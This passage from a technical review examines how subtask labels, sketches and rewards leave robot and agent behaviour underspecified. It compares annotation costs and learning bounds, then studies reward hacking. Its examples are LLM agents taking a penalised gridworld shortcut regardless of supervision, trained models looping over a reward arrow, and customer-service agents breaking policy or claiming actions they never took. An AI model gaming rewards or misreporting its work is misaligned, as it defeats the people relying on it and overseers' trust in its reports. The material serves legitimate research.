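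Black and colleagues guarded against this with a test of instruction following. They put five objects on a kitchen counter and asked the robot to move one, always the one furthest away. A policy that ignored the instruction would pick the right object only about 20 per cent of the time. π0.5 followed instructions far better than its predecessor, π0, but an improved π0 trained without subtask labels or web data came close to π0.5. Little of the improvement can therefore have come from subtask labels. Most of it came from a change that the two models shared, which was to represent actions as discrete tokens, much like words, during training.

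The RoboCasa365 results show that a policy can also follow its subtask commands closely. Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded less often when the commands were out of date, which would not have happened if it had ignored them.

### Why the results differ

The comparisons sound alike but measure different things. Some add labels during training, some add commands at run time, and some do both:

| Comparison | Where the two versions differ | Without | With |
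|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, LIBERO-Plus | Run time | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, RoboCasa365 | Both | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| *SuperSuit*, three tasks combined | Training | 62% | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues, simulation | Training | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, real robot | Training | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| *Action-Sketcher*, block stacking | Both | 9.8% | 34.5% |

Room for improvement explains part of the pattern. The gain was smallest on the benchmark where the policy already scored close to 90 per cent, and larger on tasks that it usually or often failed. But room for improvement can't explain all of it, because both *SuperSuit* and Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on tasks with plenty of room, and only Xu and colleagues found a clear benefit.

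The content of the labels may explain that difference. π0.5 has already learned to predict phrases such as "pick up the plate", so training it on more of them may teach it little. A keyframe target gives the exact joint positions for the next grasp, and a point on an image shows which cup to pick up and where, while a short phrase provides neither. If this explanation is right, a label should help most when it adds information that the policy couldn't easily infer from the scene and the overall instruction. It would also explain why a phrase had so little effect on LIBERO-Plus, if the policy could already infer the next step.

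That explanation is plausible but untested, since the studies also differ in robots, tasks and numbers of trials. The most direct test would be to fine-tune the same model on the same recordings with short phrases, with keyframes, and with phrases shuffled between segments, then run each version with and without commands. If shuffled phrases helped as much as correct ones, the benefit would come from the extra prediction task, not from knowing the subtasks. The closest thing to such a control is Xu and colleagues' target 50 steps ahead. It performed poorly, which suggests that the label's content matters, at least for keyframes.

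## How much specification work is removed, and what remains?

A gain of a few percentage points is worthwhile only if the labels that produce it take little work. Papers on weak supervision usually assume that they do. Andreas and colleagues call sketches "much easier to produce" than subgoal rewards, and Shiarlis and colleagues write that TACO matches full supervision "at a small fraction of the labelling cost", but neither group's experiments included a human annotator. The evidence on labelling effort consists of a theorem that assumes how much effort labels take, some counts of labels, and timings of people who labelled video for other purposes.

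### A bound on the expert's costs

Le and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much work the expert must do in guided DAgger, their method with inspections. They compare it with a limit for a modified version of ordinary DAgger, in which the expert first inspects each episode and labels its actions only if the agent failed.

The proof uses a much simpler agent, which chooses its meta-controller from a finite set $\mathcal M$ and each subpolicy from a finite set $\Pi$. These sets contain the expert's own policies, so there is always a correct candidate. The agent learns by the *halving algorithm*, which keeps every candidate that agrees with all the labels so far and acts by majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the agent discards them. With 1,024 candidates, it can therefore make at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ mistakes.

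Let $G$ be the number of subtasks on the list and $G^*$ the number that the expert actually uses. After $T$ episodes with at most $K$ choices of subtask each, guided DAgger has cost the expert at most

$$T I_{\text{full}}+\big(\log_2|\mathcal M|+G^*\log_2|\Pi|\big)\big(L_{\text{high}}+K I_{\text{sub}}\big)+G^*\log_2|\Pi|\;L_{\text{low}}$$

and ordinary DAgger at most

$$T I_{\text{full}}+\big(\log_2|\mathcal M|+G\log_2|\Pi|\big)\,L_{\text{full}}$$

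Here $I_{\text{full}}$ is the effort of inspecting an episode, and $I_{\text{sub}}$ is the effort of inspecting a single attempt at a subtask. The effort of labelling is $L_{\text{high}}$ for every choice of subtask in an episode, $L_{\text{low}}$ for the actions in one attempt, and $L_{\text{full}}$ for all the actions in an episode.

The first bracket in each formula is an upper bound on the number of failed episodes, because every failure involves at least one mistake and the halving algorithm makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal M|$ mistakes in choosing subtasks and $\log_2|\Pi|$ in carrying out each subtask. After a failure, the expert in ordinary DAgger labels the whole episode. In guided DAgger, the expert labels the subtask choices, inspects the attempts, and gives action labels only for an attempt that failed after a correct choice.

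Both formulas start with the same term, the cost of inspecting every episode. Without it, the ratio of the two limits is at most

$$\frac{L_{\text{high}}+K I_{\text{sub}}+L_{\text{low}}}{L_{\text{full}}}$$

If each inspection and each labelled state counts as one unit, as in the maze experiments, the ratio for ten subtasks of five steps each is $(10+10+5)/50$, or one half. For twenty subtasks of twenty steps each, it is $(20+20+20)/400$, or 15 per cent. The saving grows with the length of the task, provided that both the number of subtasks and their length grow.

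### What could cancel the saving

These ratios compare upper limits. Ordinary DAgger might make far fewer mistakes than its limit allows, which would make the real saving smaller. In the maze experiments, guided DAgger reached a given success rate with much less expert effort, but Le and colleagues calculated that effort using the same assumed effort for each type of feedback.

Both methods also require the expert to inspect episodes, which reduces the relative saving. Suppose there are about a million candidates ($2^{20}$) for the meta-controller and for each of five subpolicies, so that the agent fails at most 120 times. With ten subtasks of five steps, learning takes at most 2,900 units of expert effort with guided DAgger and 6,000 with ordinary DAgger. If the expert also inspects 1,000 episodes, the totals are 3,900 and 7,000, and the ratio of guided to ordinary effort rises from 48 to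 56 per cent. After 10,000 episodes it is 81 per cent.

Very short subtasks remove the saving. For ten subtasks of two steps each, the ratio is $(10+10+2)/20$, or 110 per cent. The expert does more work in total than by labelling the actions directly, because there is a subtask to choose and check for every two actions.

The effort needed for each inspection matters even more. It is low only if the final state shows whether the attempt succeeded. To know whether a robot bumped into anyone on the way to the elevator, an inspector would have to watch the whole trip. If inspecting a five-step attempt takes 5 units of effort instead of 1, the ratio for ten such subtasks rises from 50 to 130 per cent.

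On the other hand, treating every label as equal work may understate how much work is saved. In a maze, the subtask "go east" and the action "step right" are about equally easy to specify. With a robot arm, most people could name the next subtask, but hardly anyone could state the right torque for each joint.

### How many bits are in a sketch?

We can also compare kinds of supervision by how many possibilities they rule out. In the Dial test of Shiarlis and colleagues, a simulated arm enters a four-digit PIN in about 200 steps. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so a sketch that names one supplies

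$$\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3\text{ bits}$$

The sketch leaves open which three of the 199 gaps between steps contain the boundaries. Marking them would supply a further

$$\log_2\binom{199}{3}\approx 20.3\text{ bits}$$

The sketch thus contains about 40 per cent of the information in a fully marked segmentation, and TACO must infer the rest from the recorded actions. About half of the boundary information is fine detail, because allowing boundaries only at every tenth step would leave 969 combinations, or about 10 bits.

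For the maze, the same count gives at most 23 bits for ten choices among five subtasks and at most 100 bits for fifty choices among four moves. By this measure, high-level labels contain less than a quarter as much information as action labels.

But bits measure how much a label narrows down the possibilities, not how long a person takes to provide it. Someone who knows the PIN can type it in two seconds. Finding the exact step at which the arm finishes with one digit supplies seven or eight bits, but may take half a minute of moving back and forth through the recording. An annotator who doesn't know the PIN has to watch the whole recording even to write the sketch.

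### How long people take

Researchers who study human activity in video have timed this kind of work. For *SF-Net* (2020), a method of finding actions in long videos, annotators labelled 21 videos with a total length of 93 minutes. *Weakly Supervised Temporal Action Localization with Segment-Level Labels* (2020) reports annotation time as a fraction of video length for two collections, THUMOS14 and ActivityNet. The table converts everything to seconds of work per minute of video:

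| Timing | Which actions occur | One moment in each action | Start and end of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SF-Net* | 45 | 50 | 300 |
| *Segment-Level Labels*, THUMOS14 | 14 | – | 70 |
| *Segment-Level Labels*, ActivityNet | 15 | – | 87 |

Annotating boundaries took roughly five to seven times as long as annotating names. The absolute times vary a lot, presumably because the videos and software differed.

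The names in the first column have no order, so they give slightly less information than a sketch. Video researchers call an ordered list of actions a *transcript*. According to *Temporal Action Segmentation from Timestamp Supervision* (2021), marking one moment in each action takes no longer than writing the transcript, because the annotator can play the video fast and press a button whenever an action occurs. If so, people who write sketches for recordings could also mark one moment in each subtask without spending more time. TACO could use these marks by excluding every alignment that assigns a marked moment to the wrong subtask, which would rule out the very early or very late boundaries on which its training can get stuck.

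*A Generalized & Robust Framework For Timestamp Supervision in Temporal Action Segmentation* (Rahaman, Singhania and colleagues, 2022) reports a much smaller saving. Marking one frame per action took only 35 per cent less time than full labelling, even though well under 1 per cent of the frames needed a label. Annotators had to watch the whole video carefully to avoid missing actions, and they sometimes missed one anyway.

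Differences in the type of video may explain part of the disagreement. In the videos that Rahaman and colleagues used, each action begins as the last one ends, so one mark per switch is enough for a full segmentation. Isolated actions in a longer video need both a start and an end mark. Robot demonstrations are more like the continuous videos, so the saving from a sketch may be closer to 35 per cent than to a factor of six.

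Missed actions are a problem for sketches too, because a sketch with a missing name excludes the true alignment. TACO does not account for missing names. Rahaman and colleagues handle missed actions by allowing for a possible unmarked action between any two marks. Their method lost little accuracy when up to 20 per cent of the actions had no mark.

In *ATLAS*, Stanovcic, Sliwowski and Lee (2026) timed people marking actions such as "grasp", "align" and "release" in three recorded robot demonstrations of gear assembly, each one to two minutes long. Their software reduced the time per action by at least 6 per cent compared with ELAN, a tool widely used in linguistics. The study compared tools, not kinds of label, so it can't show how much time a sketch would save. It does show why boundaries take effort: when annotators could see robot signals such as the state of the gripper beside the video,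 their boundary error was about a fifth of what it was with video alone. Two people who were very experienced with the task placed their boundaries only 0.033 seconds apart on average.

No published study seems to have timed people writing sketches and marking boundaries for the same robot recordings. The time saved by writing only sketches would also depend on who does the labelling. An operator just told to enter 0516 already knows the sketch, and could mark the boundaries by pressing a key after each digit. *MimicGen* (2023) generates robot training data from a few human demonstrations. It lets a person mark the end of each subtask either while demonstrating or afterwards, and neither takes long with so few demonstrations.

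### What each method still needs

Labels are only one part of the specification burden. The table lists the other inputs for the main methods:

| Method | Subtask vocabulary | Reward or test for the whole task | Pseudo-rewards | Termination predicates | Demonstrations | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches with reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, for every task | No | No, learns STOP | No | Yes, by sketch length |
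| TACO | Yes | No | No | No, learns STOP | Yes, each with a sketch | No |
| Hierarchical cloning | Yes | No | No | No, learns from marked boundaries | Yes, with boundaries | No |
| Guided DAgger | Yes | The expert's inspection | No | No, learns from the expert's labels | Some, to start with | No |
| Hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning | Yes | The expert's inspection | Yes, for every subtask | Yes, for every subtask | No | No |

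Sketches do remove the need for pseudo-rewards and termination predicates, as Andreas and colleagues claim, but their agent needs a reward for each of several related tasks and easier tasks to start on. TACO avoids rewards but needs demonstrations. The hybrid needs neither demonstrations nor action labels, but it is the only method in the table that needs a program to judge every subtask. The best choice depends on what a project already has. A game comes with rewards, while a laboratory with a remote-controlled robot can record demonstrations more easily than it can write a test of whether a kitchen is tidy.

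TACO and hierarchical cloning learn entirely from recordings. In the other three methods, the agent acts and fails during training, so someone also has to provide a simulator or a robot that can withstand the failures.

### Four rectangles on a screen

Work can move from labels to code, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge. The program that supplied the hybrid's high-level labels needed a detector for each subtask, so Le and colleagues drew a small rectangle on the screen around each of the four landmarks, such as the door. A subtask counts as complete once at least 30 per cent of the pixels in its rectangle have changed. Le and colleagues point out that whoever sets this up must understand the room but needn't be able to play the game.

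This is an excellent trade-off in a room where the view is fixed and the landmarks don't move, but it would be a poor one for a robot with a wrist camera, since every arm movement changes most of the image. The pixel test also doesn't check what caused the change, so anything else that filled enough of the rectangle could trigger it.

Detectors can influence the choice of subtasks too. Le and colleagues write that a designer would in principle choose the decomposition that makes feedback most convenient. A detector can check "go to the bottom of the stair" by testing whether the player is inside a rectangle on the screen, but this test doesn't work for "keep away from the obstacles", although a player has to do both. They leave open how an agent could learn the termination predicate while learning to act.

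*MimicGen* makes a similar choice for its simulated tasks. A program divides a coffee-making demonstration into subtasks by reading the exact state of the robot and the objects and detecting when the robot has grasped the mug, put it down, grasped the coffee pod and closed the lid. These tests were either already available or easy to write. In a real kitchen, the exact positions of the objects aren't available, so a person would mark the subtask endings by hand.

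Automatic labels can create new work because people may have to check them. The last stage of training for *ProcVLM* used only about 15,000 of the recordings that had passed human review.

### Experts that had already solved the task

The experiments also leave out the work of making the expert. The program that labelled the maze used *value iteration*, an algorithm that needs a complete map. Anyone who can run it can already solve the maze, so they have no practical need for an agent that learns from the labels.

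TACO's demonstrations also required specification work. TACO itself needs no reward, but in the crafting game somebody had to supply rewards to train the agent that recorded the demonstrations. In Dial, the controller moved the arm to joint angles that somebody had set in advance.

### Do longer tasks need more demonstrations?

Part of the argument for hierarchy is that ordinary imitation becomes expensive on long tasks. The analysis of cloning by Foster and colleagues weakens this argument. Under the conditions that rule out quadratic growth, their bound on the clone's expected shortfall after $n$ demonstrations is of order

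$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the maximum total reward the task can give, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the clone chooses from. The formula does not include the horizon. If the task gives a single reward of 1 for finished planks, $R$ is 1 however many steps it takes to make them. If the agent learns a separate policy for each step, the bound again grows with the horizon.

If 100 demonstrations are enough for a 50-step task, the bound gives no reason to expect that a 500-step task would need more, as long as its policy is no harder to identify. Recording 100 demonstrations of the longer task would still take the demonstrator ten times as long.

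In the comparison by Le and colleagues, the bound on labeling effort for ordinary DAgger grows linearly with the horizon, not quadratically, because a longer episode contains more actions to label. DAgger's weakness is that the expert has to label an entire failed episode, when a few well-chosen states might be enough.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that asks about one state at a time. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks a random state from the run, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the policy immediately. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards, as in the bound for DAgger. After $N$ labels over a horizon of $H$ steps, the shortfall is at most of order

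$$\frac{uH\log|\Pi|}{N}$$

For cloning from demonstrations with $N$ steps in total, the bound is the same expression with $R$ in place of $u$. By these bounds, one label on the learner's own state is as useful as $R/u$ steps of demonstration.

Interactive labels probably take longer to give. A demonstrator supplies fifty action labels by playing for fifty steps, whereas an expert who labels scattered states has to work out each situation afresh. If each interactive label takes $C$ times as long as a demonstrated step, interactive labels are worth requesting when $C$ is well below $R/u$. If finishing the task is worth 1 and a wrong step loses at most 0.1 because the expert can nearly always recover, an interactive label could take several times as long as a demonstrated step and still be a better use of the expert's time. If a wrong step can land the agent in lava and lose the full value of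 1, $R/u$ is 1 and the bound does not justify spending extra time on interactive labels.

Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps. On several of them, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, and the gains were smaller on the easier ones. The experts were trained networks, so these experiments don't measure $C$ for a person.

Guided DAgger reduces expert effort partly by requesting five action labels after a failure instead of fifty. STAGGER requests only one and uses no subtasks, so the hierarchy may not be the source of guided DAgger's advantage. Comparing guided DAgger with single-state queries, with the same effort assigned to each type of label, would test this. If the advantage disappeared, the saving would have come from requesting fewer labels rather than from knowing the subtasks.

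### When a hierarchy provably shortens trial and error

For reinforcement learning, theory supports hierarchy more directly, though under demanding conditions. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, analyse an agent that learns its meta-controller and subpolicies at the same time. Take a building with $m$ rooms that all work alike, each with $n$ positions. An episode has $K$ subtasks of $h$ steps, and the agent can choose among $A$ actions. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, the agent finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best hierarchical one after at most about

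$$\frac{nAK^2h^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. The corresponding limit for the same kind of learner without a hierarchy is $m$ times as high. With sixteen rooms, the hierarchy reduces the limit to a sixteenth, because whatever the agent learns about crossing one room applies to the other fifteen.

The advantage is less certain when the agent can earn rewards throughout the task. In that case, the hierarchical limit is lower only if $h^2$ is less than $m$. With five-step subtasks, that requires more than 25 rooms.

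In simulated buildings with nine-cell rooms, the hierarchical learner's training time grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms. The ordinary learner became too slow to run beyond 100 rooms. In small buildings, the hierarchical learner found a good enough policy sooner than the ordinary learner but took longer to confirm that it was good enough.

This agent is given far more than a list of names: it also gets a way to convert every state into a room and a position, a separate reward for every subtask, and the number of steps at each level. The result is therefore better evidence for methods with pseudo-rewards, such as the hybrid, than for sketches.

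The proof also requires that any subpolicy earning nearly the best possible subtask reward end in nearly the same places as the best subpolicy and collect nearly as much reward for the overall task. Jonsson and colleagues give examples where this fails. If one exit from a room earns 1 and another earns 0.99, a subpolicy that uses the second earns nearly the best subtask reward but leaves the agent in a different room. If a subtask becomes impossible partway through, the subpolicy can go in any direction without losing subtask reward. And if the overall task rewards something along the way that the subtask doesn't, two subpolicies can earn the same subtask reward but different amounts of overall reward.

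In all the cases they know of that meet the condition, the best subpolicy for each subtask always ends in one particular state. "Get wood" would fail the condition on any map with two pieces of wood within reach if both gave the same subtask reward.

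## What does a subtask label leave undecided inside the subtask?

The label "get wood" doesn't specify which wood the agent takes, how it reaches it, or when it treats the subtask as finished. If wood from somebody's fence earns the same reward as other wood, training gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

### Behaviours with the same score

Every training method gives a policy $\pi$ some score $S(\pi)$, such as its discounted reward or the probability it assigns to the recorded actions. The *indistinguishable set* of a policy contains all the policies with the same score:

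$$[\pi]=\{\pi' : S(\pi')=S(\pi)\}$$

Training pushes the agent towards the behaviours that score highest but doesn't favour any one of them over the others. Which one the agent ends up with depends on the random starting weights, the order of the episodes and which behaviours are easiest for the network to learn, none of which has anything to do with what the person wanted.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents exploit flawed rewards, calls such sets equivalence classes. It treats a reward as a lossy compression of many features of a behaviour, such as truthfulness and safety, into a single number. For instance, a grader that looks only at the conclusion can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark.

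The size of the set depends on the supervision:

| Supervision | What determines the low-level behaviour | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch and end reward | The task reward, including its preference for speed | Anything that changes neither success nor the number of steps |
| Sketch and demonstrations | The demonstrator's habits | Behaviour in states that the recordings don't contain |
| High-level labels and pseudo-rewards | The completion test and the penalty for each step | Anything the test doesn't measure, including effects on later subtasks |

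The office agent's choice of the nearest coffee machine was a mistake because of its effects on later subtasks. Similarly, a pseudo-reward for "get wood" would not discourage an agent from damaging the toolshed while fetching wood, but an end reward would, because the agent could not then make the planks.

Demonstrations narrow the possible behaviour much more, because they contain an action for every recorded step. But two policies that agree on all the recorded states have the same likelihood, even if they differ elsewhere. If a policy has learned to ignore its instructions, as some robot policies do, the subtask name may not narrow its behaviour at all.

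### Seventy routes to one piece of wood

Suppose the wood lies four cells to the right of the agent and four cells up. A vase stands two cells to the right of the agent and two cells up. Walking through the vase breaks it but doesn't slow the agent down.

A shortest path has eight steps, four to the right and four up, in any order. There are

$$\binom{8}{4}=70$$

such paths. A path crosses the middle cell if exactly two of its first four steps go right, which leaves two steps right and two up for the second half. That makes

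$$\binom{4}{2}\binom{4}{2}=36$$

paths that break the vase and 34 that don't.

With a sketch and a reward for finished planks, all 70 paths earn the same reward. If the agent finishes the planks 18 steps after it sets out, the discounted reward is $0.9^{18}$, or about 0.15, with or without the vase. A pseudo-reward of 1 for the wood, minus 0.01 for each of the seven earlier steps, is also the same on every path, at 0.93.

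An agent that chose between right and up by tossing a coin would break the vase in 37.5 per cent of episodes. But training tends to make a policy more predictable, so the agent may well settle on a single path and break the vase every time or never. Two training runs that differ only in their starting weights could produce one agent that always breaks the vase and another that never does, with the same success rate.

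A tie is also fairly lucky. If the vase stood in a narrow passage and going around it took two extra steps, the careful route would earn $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and a pseudo-reward of 0.91. Both rewards would then train the agent to break the vase.

A demonstration could show the agent which route to take. If the demonstrator walks along the bottom row and then straight up, the "get wood" subpolicy learns to do the same and avoids hitting the vase. But the recording doesn't show whether the demonstrator was protecting the vase or just likes to go right first. If somebody moves the vase to the bottom row, a clone that has learned "right first" will walk into it. To teach the agent to avoid the vase, the recordings would have to show the vase in several places.

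### Where does "get wood" end?

The agent can also divide the work between subpolicies in different ways. Suppose the toolshed is six steps from the wood. "Get wood" can end with STOP right after the pickup or after any of the six steps, leaving the rest of the walk to "use toolshed". STOP doesn't change the world and each subpolicy uses it once, so the agent takes the same primitive actions and earns the same reward in all seven cases. Combined with the 70 paths to the wood, this gives 490 ways to perform the two subtasks for the same reward.

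Sharing subpolicies between tasks, which gives the names their meaning in the first place, removes some of this ambiguity. The task list of Andreas and colleagues shows what follows "get wood" in each of the eight sketches that contain it:

| Next subtask | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Use toolshed | Planks, bed |
| Use workbench | Sticks, shears, axe, gem |
| Use factory | Bridge, gold |

If "get wood" always included a walk towards the toolshed after the pickup, the agent would waste steps in most of the other tasks. But if the toolshed and the workbench are both east of the wood, "get wood" can include the walk east up to the point where the two routes split, without adding steps to any task.

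The inventory also lets a subpolicy behave differently in different tasks. In the sketches for the bridge and for gold, "get iron" comes before "get wood". In the other six, iron comes later or not at all. An agent that picks up wood while it already has iron must therefore be on one of those two tasks, where it always goes to the factory next. Andreas and colleagues withhold the task's identity from the subpolicies, but a subpolicy can infer enough of it here from the inventory. "Get wood" could walk all the way to the factory in these two tasks and stop right after the pickup in the others. The reward would be the same as if it always stopped at the wood.

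A misplaced boundary does no harm until the subpolicy is used in a new combination. If a new sketch had "use workbench" after getting iron and wood, the agent might head for the factory first. Misplaced boundaries could account for some of the failures on the two held-out tasks, but Andreas and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent completed, not where each subpolicy stopped.

Even with demonstrations, where a subtask ends remains ambiguous, since TACO puts the boundary wherever the recorded actions are easiest to predict. A termination predicate removes this ambiguity because someone has specified when the subtask ends.

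### Losing a life to save a walk

A completion test can specify where a subtask ends without specifying how the agent gets there. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent that has the key could deliberately lose a life, reappear at the starting position and skip most of the walk back to the stair. Le and colleagues blocked this shortcut.

The game's rewards don't discourage this. They are 100 points for the key and 300 for opening the door, and the agent keeps the points when it dies. The subtask's pixel detector wouldn't discourage it either.

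The pseudo-reward of −1 for losing a life helps discourage dying as a shortcut. If the subtask continued after the death, an agent that died and then reached the stair would earn at most $-1+1=0$, while one that walked back would earn something positive. The limit of one life per episode rules the shortcut out completely. This limit was easy to add, but only after somebody had thought of the shortcut.

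Whether the shortcut is cheating depends on what the designer cares about. If only opening the door matters, losing a spare life is an efficient way to get back to the stair. If the game is practice for controlling a robot that has only one body, the agent has learned something useless. The subtask name is "go back to the stair" in both cases.

### When every subtask passes and the task still fails

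Hierarchical guidance relies on the assumption of Le and colleagues that right choices and passed subtasks add up to a passed task. With $g_h$ for the agent's choice at decision $h$ and $\mu^*(s_h)$ for the expert's, it reads:

$$g_h=\mu^*(s_h)\ \text{ and attempt } h \text{ passes, for all } h\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the task passes}$$

This is reasonable in their maze, because an agent that goes through the right doors and then to the target has completed the task.

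The assumption fails when the person also cares about the vase. Suppose the agent finishes the planks but breaks the vase on the way, so the expert marks the episode as failed. In guided DAgger, the expert then labels the choices of subtask, which were all correct, and inspects the attempt at each subtask. Both attempts pass because the agent got the wood and used the toolshed. The expert therefore gives no action labels, the subpolicies receive no new training data, and the agent breaks the vase again in the next episode.

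The hybrid method does slightly worse. Because all the choices match the labels, the agent stores every step of the failed episode in its replay buffers. These steps include a pseudo-reward of 1 for walking through the vase, so the agent gets further training on the behaviour that made the expert fail the episode.

The expert could instead fail the attempt at "get wood". In guided DAgger this would fix the problem, since the expert would then label the right actions for that attempt. But it changes what "pass" means, and the expert may no longer be able to judge an attempt by glancing at the final state. The expert would still see a broken vase at the end, but couldn't tell from the final state that the agent had nearly hit somebody.

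In a footnote, Le and colleagues mention a related problem with chatbots that book flights and hotels. The conversation has subtasks such as asking for dates and offering flights, and developers typically add a separate program to enforce constraints that apply across subtasks. For example, a £400 flight and a £300 hotel might each look acceptable but together exceed a £600 budget. The program can check a budget by adding up prices, but somebody would have to decide what to measure before a program could check for careless walking.

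### Hidden rewards in small worlds

We know what the person wanted in the vase example because we made up the example. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses a similar arrangement in its experiments, which adapt the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, for language models. In the worlds that test for flawed rewards, the agent has an *observed* reward, and the researchers separately calculate a *hidden* reward that measures what the designer wanted.

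Three of the worlds are closely related to the problems above. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way and should avoid moves it can't undo. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut runs through a penalised cell, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns a reward each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction.

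The table shows average scores over 100 episodes for two of the four models they tested without further training:

| World | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Sokoban is the closest to the vase. The gap there is modest, between 6 and 10 points for all four models, and Çağatan and Zhao give it little weight. They emphasize Absent Supervisor more, where all the models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

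The prompts contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, so a model that took the shortcut violated no instruction. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the lack of instructions explained the failures by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the "Thinking" version reached without being told. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause. That conclusion seems too strong, because a 31-point improvement from one instruction is large. The Instruct model may also play the game badly, since its observed reward was low too (6.8 with the instruction).

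Training on the observed reward gives clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning. Before training, all four scored poorly on both rewards, with no comparable gap between the two. After training, the largest model earned an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25 in Absent Supervisor, although this run ended before it had fully converged. In Boat Race, the two larger models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Changing the training method to encourage exploration or assign credit more precisely did not remove the problem.

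The arrows work much like pseudo-rewards for parts of a lap. Le and colleagues' hybrid method has some protection against this loop, because a subtask ends once the agent completes it and the meta-controller then chooses another. It has no such protection against careless behaviour before then.

One of the good scores was also misleading. In a world that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off cell for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose. Similarly, an agent that happened to learn one of the 34 paths around the vase would look careful even if it had not learned to avoid the vase, and the only way to tell would be to move the vase.

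These worlds are tiny, and Çağatan and Zhao say it is still unclear whether the results apply to agents that use tools or write code.

### Customer service with the right ending

For agents that use tools, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that check the end state. In τ-bench, a language-model agent handles requests from simulated airline and shop customers, and it succeeds if, for example, the database ends up with the right bookings. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked the conversations for violations such as breaking company policy, inventing details or claiming to have done something that never happened. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the reported successes contained at least one violation. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts was between 18 and 58 per cent by the benchmark's own standard, and between 2 and 24 per cent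 when every violation counted as a failure.

The exact figures deserve some caution because GPT-5 judged the conversations and was also one of the three agents tested. A violation can also be trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a customer with seven flight reservations who asks for help with bookings that clash. The agent finds the overlaps and cancels the two reservations she chooses, and the benchmark gives it a perfect score. The paper's own tool, which extracts rules from the agent's instructions and checks the conversation against them, gives it 85 out of 100. The agent lost points for writing to the customer in the same message as a database command, remarking that her itinerary now made more sense, and failing to check that the cancellations had gone through. Of these, only the missing check could have hidden a real failure.

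In these cases the airline's rules were in the agent's instructions, whereas nobody had told the agent about the vase. Only the score left the agent's behaviour undecided. But if a developer used that score as a training reward, the rules would have no influence on what the agent learned. Wang and colleagues make the same point about agents in general in their survey, where they say that a reward for the final state alone leaves the earlier steps unconstrained. One of their examples is an agent that calls a search tool because the task requires it and then guesses the answer anyway.

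### When carelessness costs the agent its reward

An end reward can sometimes discourage careless behaviour even without a penalty for it. If the vase were a brick wall, no successful path would go through it. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) demonstrates this with five agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. It tested each agent with and without a guard that intervenes to prevent collisions, under two versions of the simulator's physics.

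In the usual version of the simulator, an agent that hits an obstacle slides along it and carries on. The guard didn't change the success rate there, but it raised the share of successes without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points. In the other version, an agent that hits an obstacle doesn't move forward, so collisions affect whether it succeeds. There, the same guard raised the same agents' success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 points.

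Robot arms can show the same dependence. *VLSA* (2025) reports that π0.5, a household robot policy, collided with obstacles and failed when it had to put a bowl on top of a cabinet in a cluttered simulation. It succeeded with a safety filter that adjusted its movements. A reward for finishing the task would push the agent towards avoiding collisions here, but only those that get in the robot's way. Knocking over a glass at the edge of the table might not affect the bowl, which is why *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) counts successes without any collision separately from successes overall.

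### Why leave anything undecided?

The choices a subtask label leaves open are much of the reason to use one. "Get wood" works on any map that has wood, whereas a list of eight moves works on only one. Labels also let people direct a robot without knowing how to move its joints, as in Niu and Gu's maze.

An agent that can choose how to complete a subtask can also do better than the expert. Suppose a demonstrator takes twelve steps to reach the wood because they haven't noticed an eight-step route. A subpolicy cloned from the demonstration learns the twelve-step route, but an agent that learns from reward can find the shorter one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the value of reaching the wood from $0.9^{12}$, or 0.28, to $0.9^8$, or 0.43.

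Strict checks on how an agent works can therefore do harm too. *DynSTEER* (2026), which evaluates language-model agents at each stage of a task, criticises benchmarks that compare an agent's steps with a single reference solution, because many tasks have several valid ones. On the grid with the vase, such a benchmark would reject 69 of the 70 shortest paths, including 33 or 34 safe ones.

However, the methods an agent finds when left free to choose are better only in the sense that they earn a higher reward. If the reward measures speed, the agent may find a faster route than the expert knew. It will find a gentler route only by luck, and if that route is slower, training will steer the agent away from it. Freedom is therefore most useful when the expert doesn't know the best method but the reward would score it highly. The danger is greatest when the reward leaves out some of the expert's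 preferences.

Fortunately, protecting the vase takes much less information than dictating a route. To pick one path out of 70, a person has to supply

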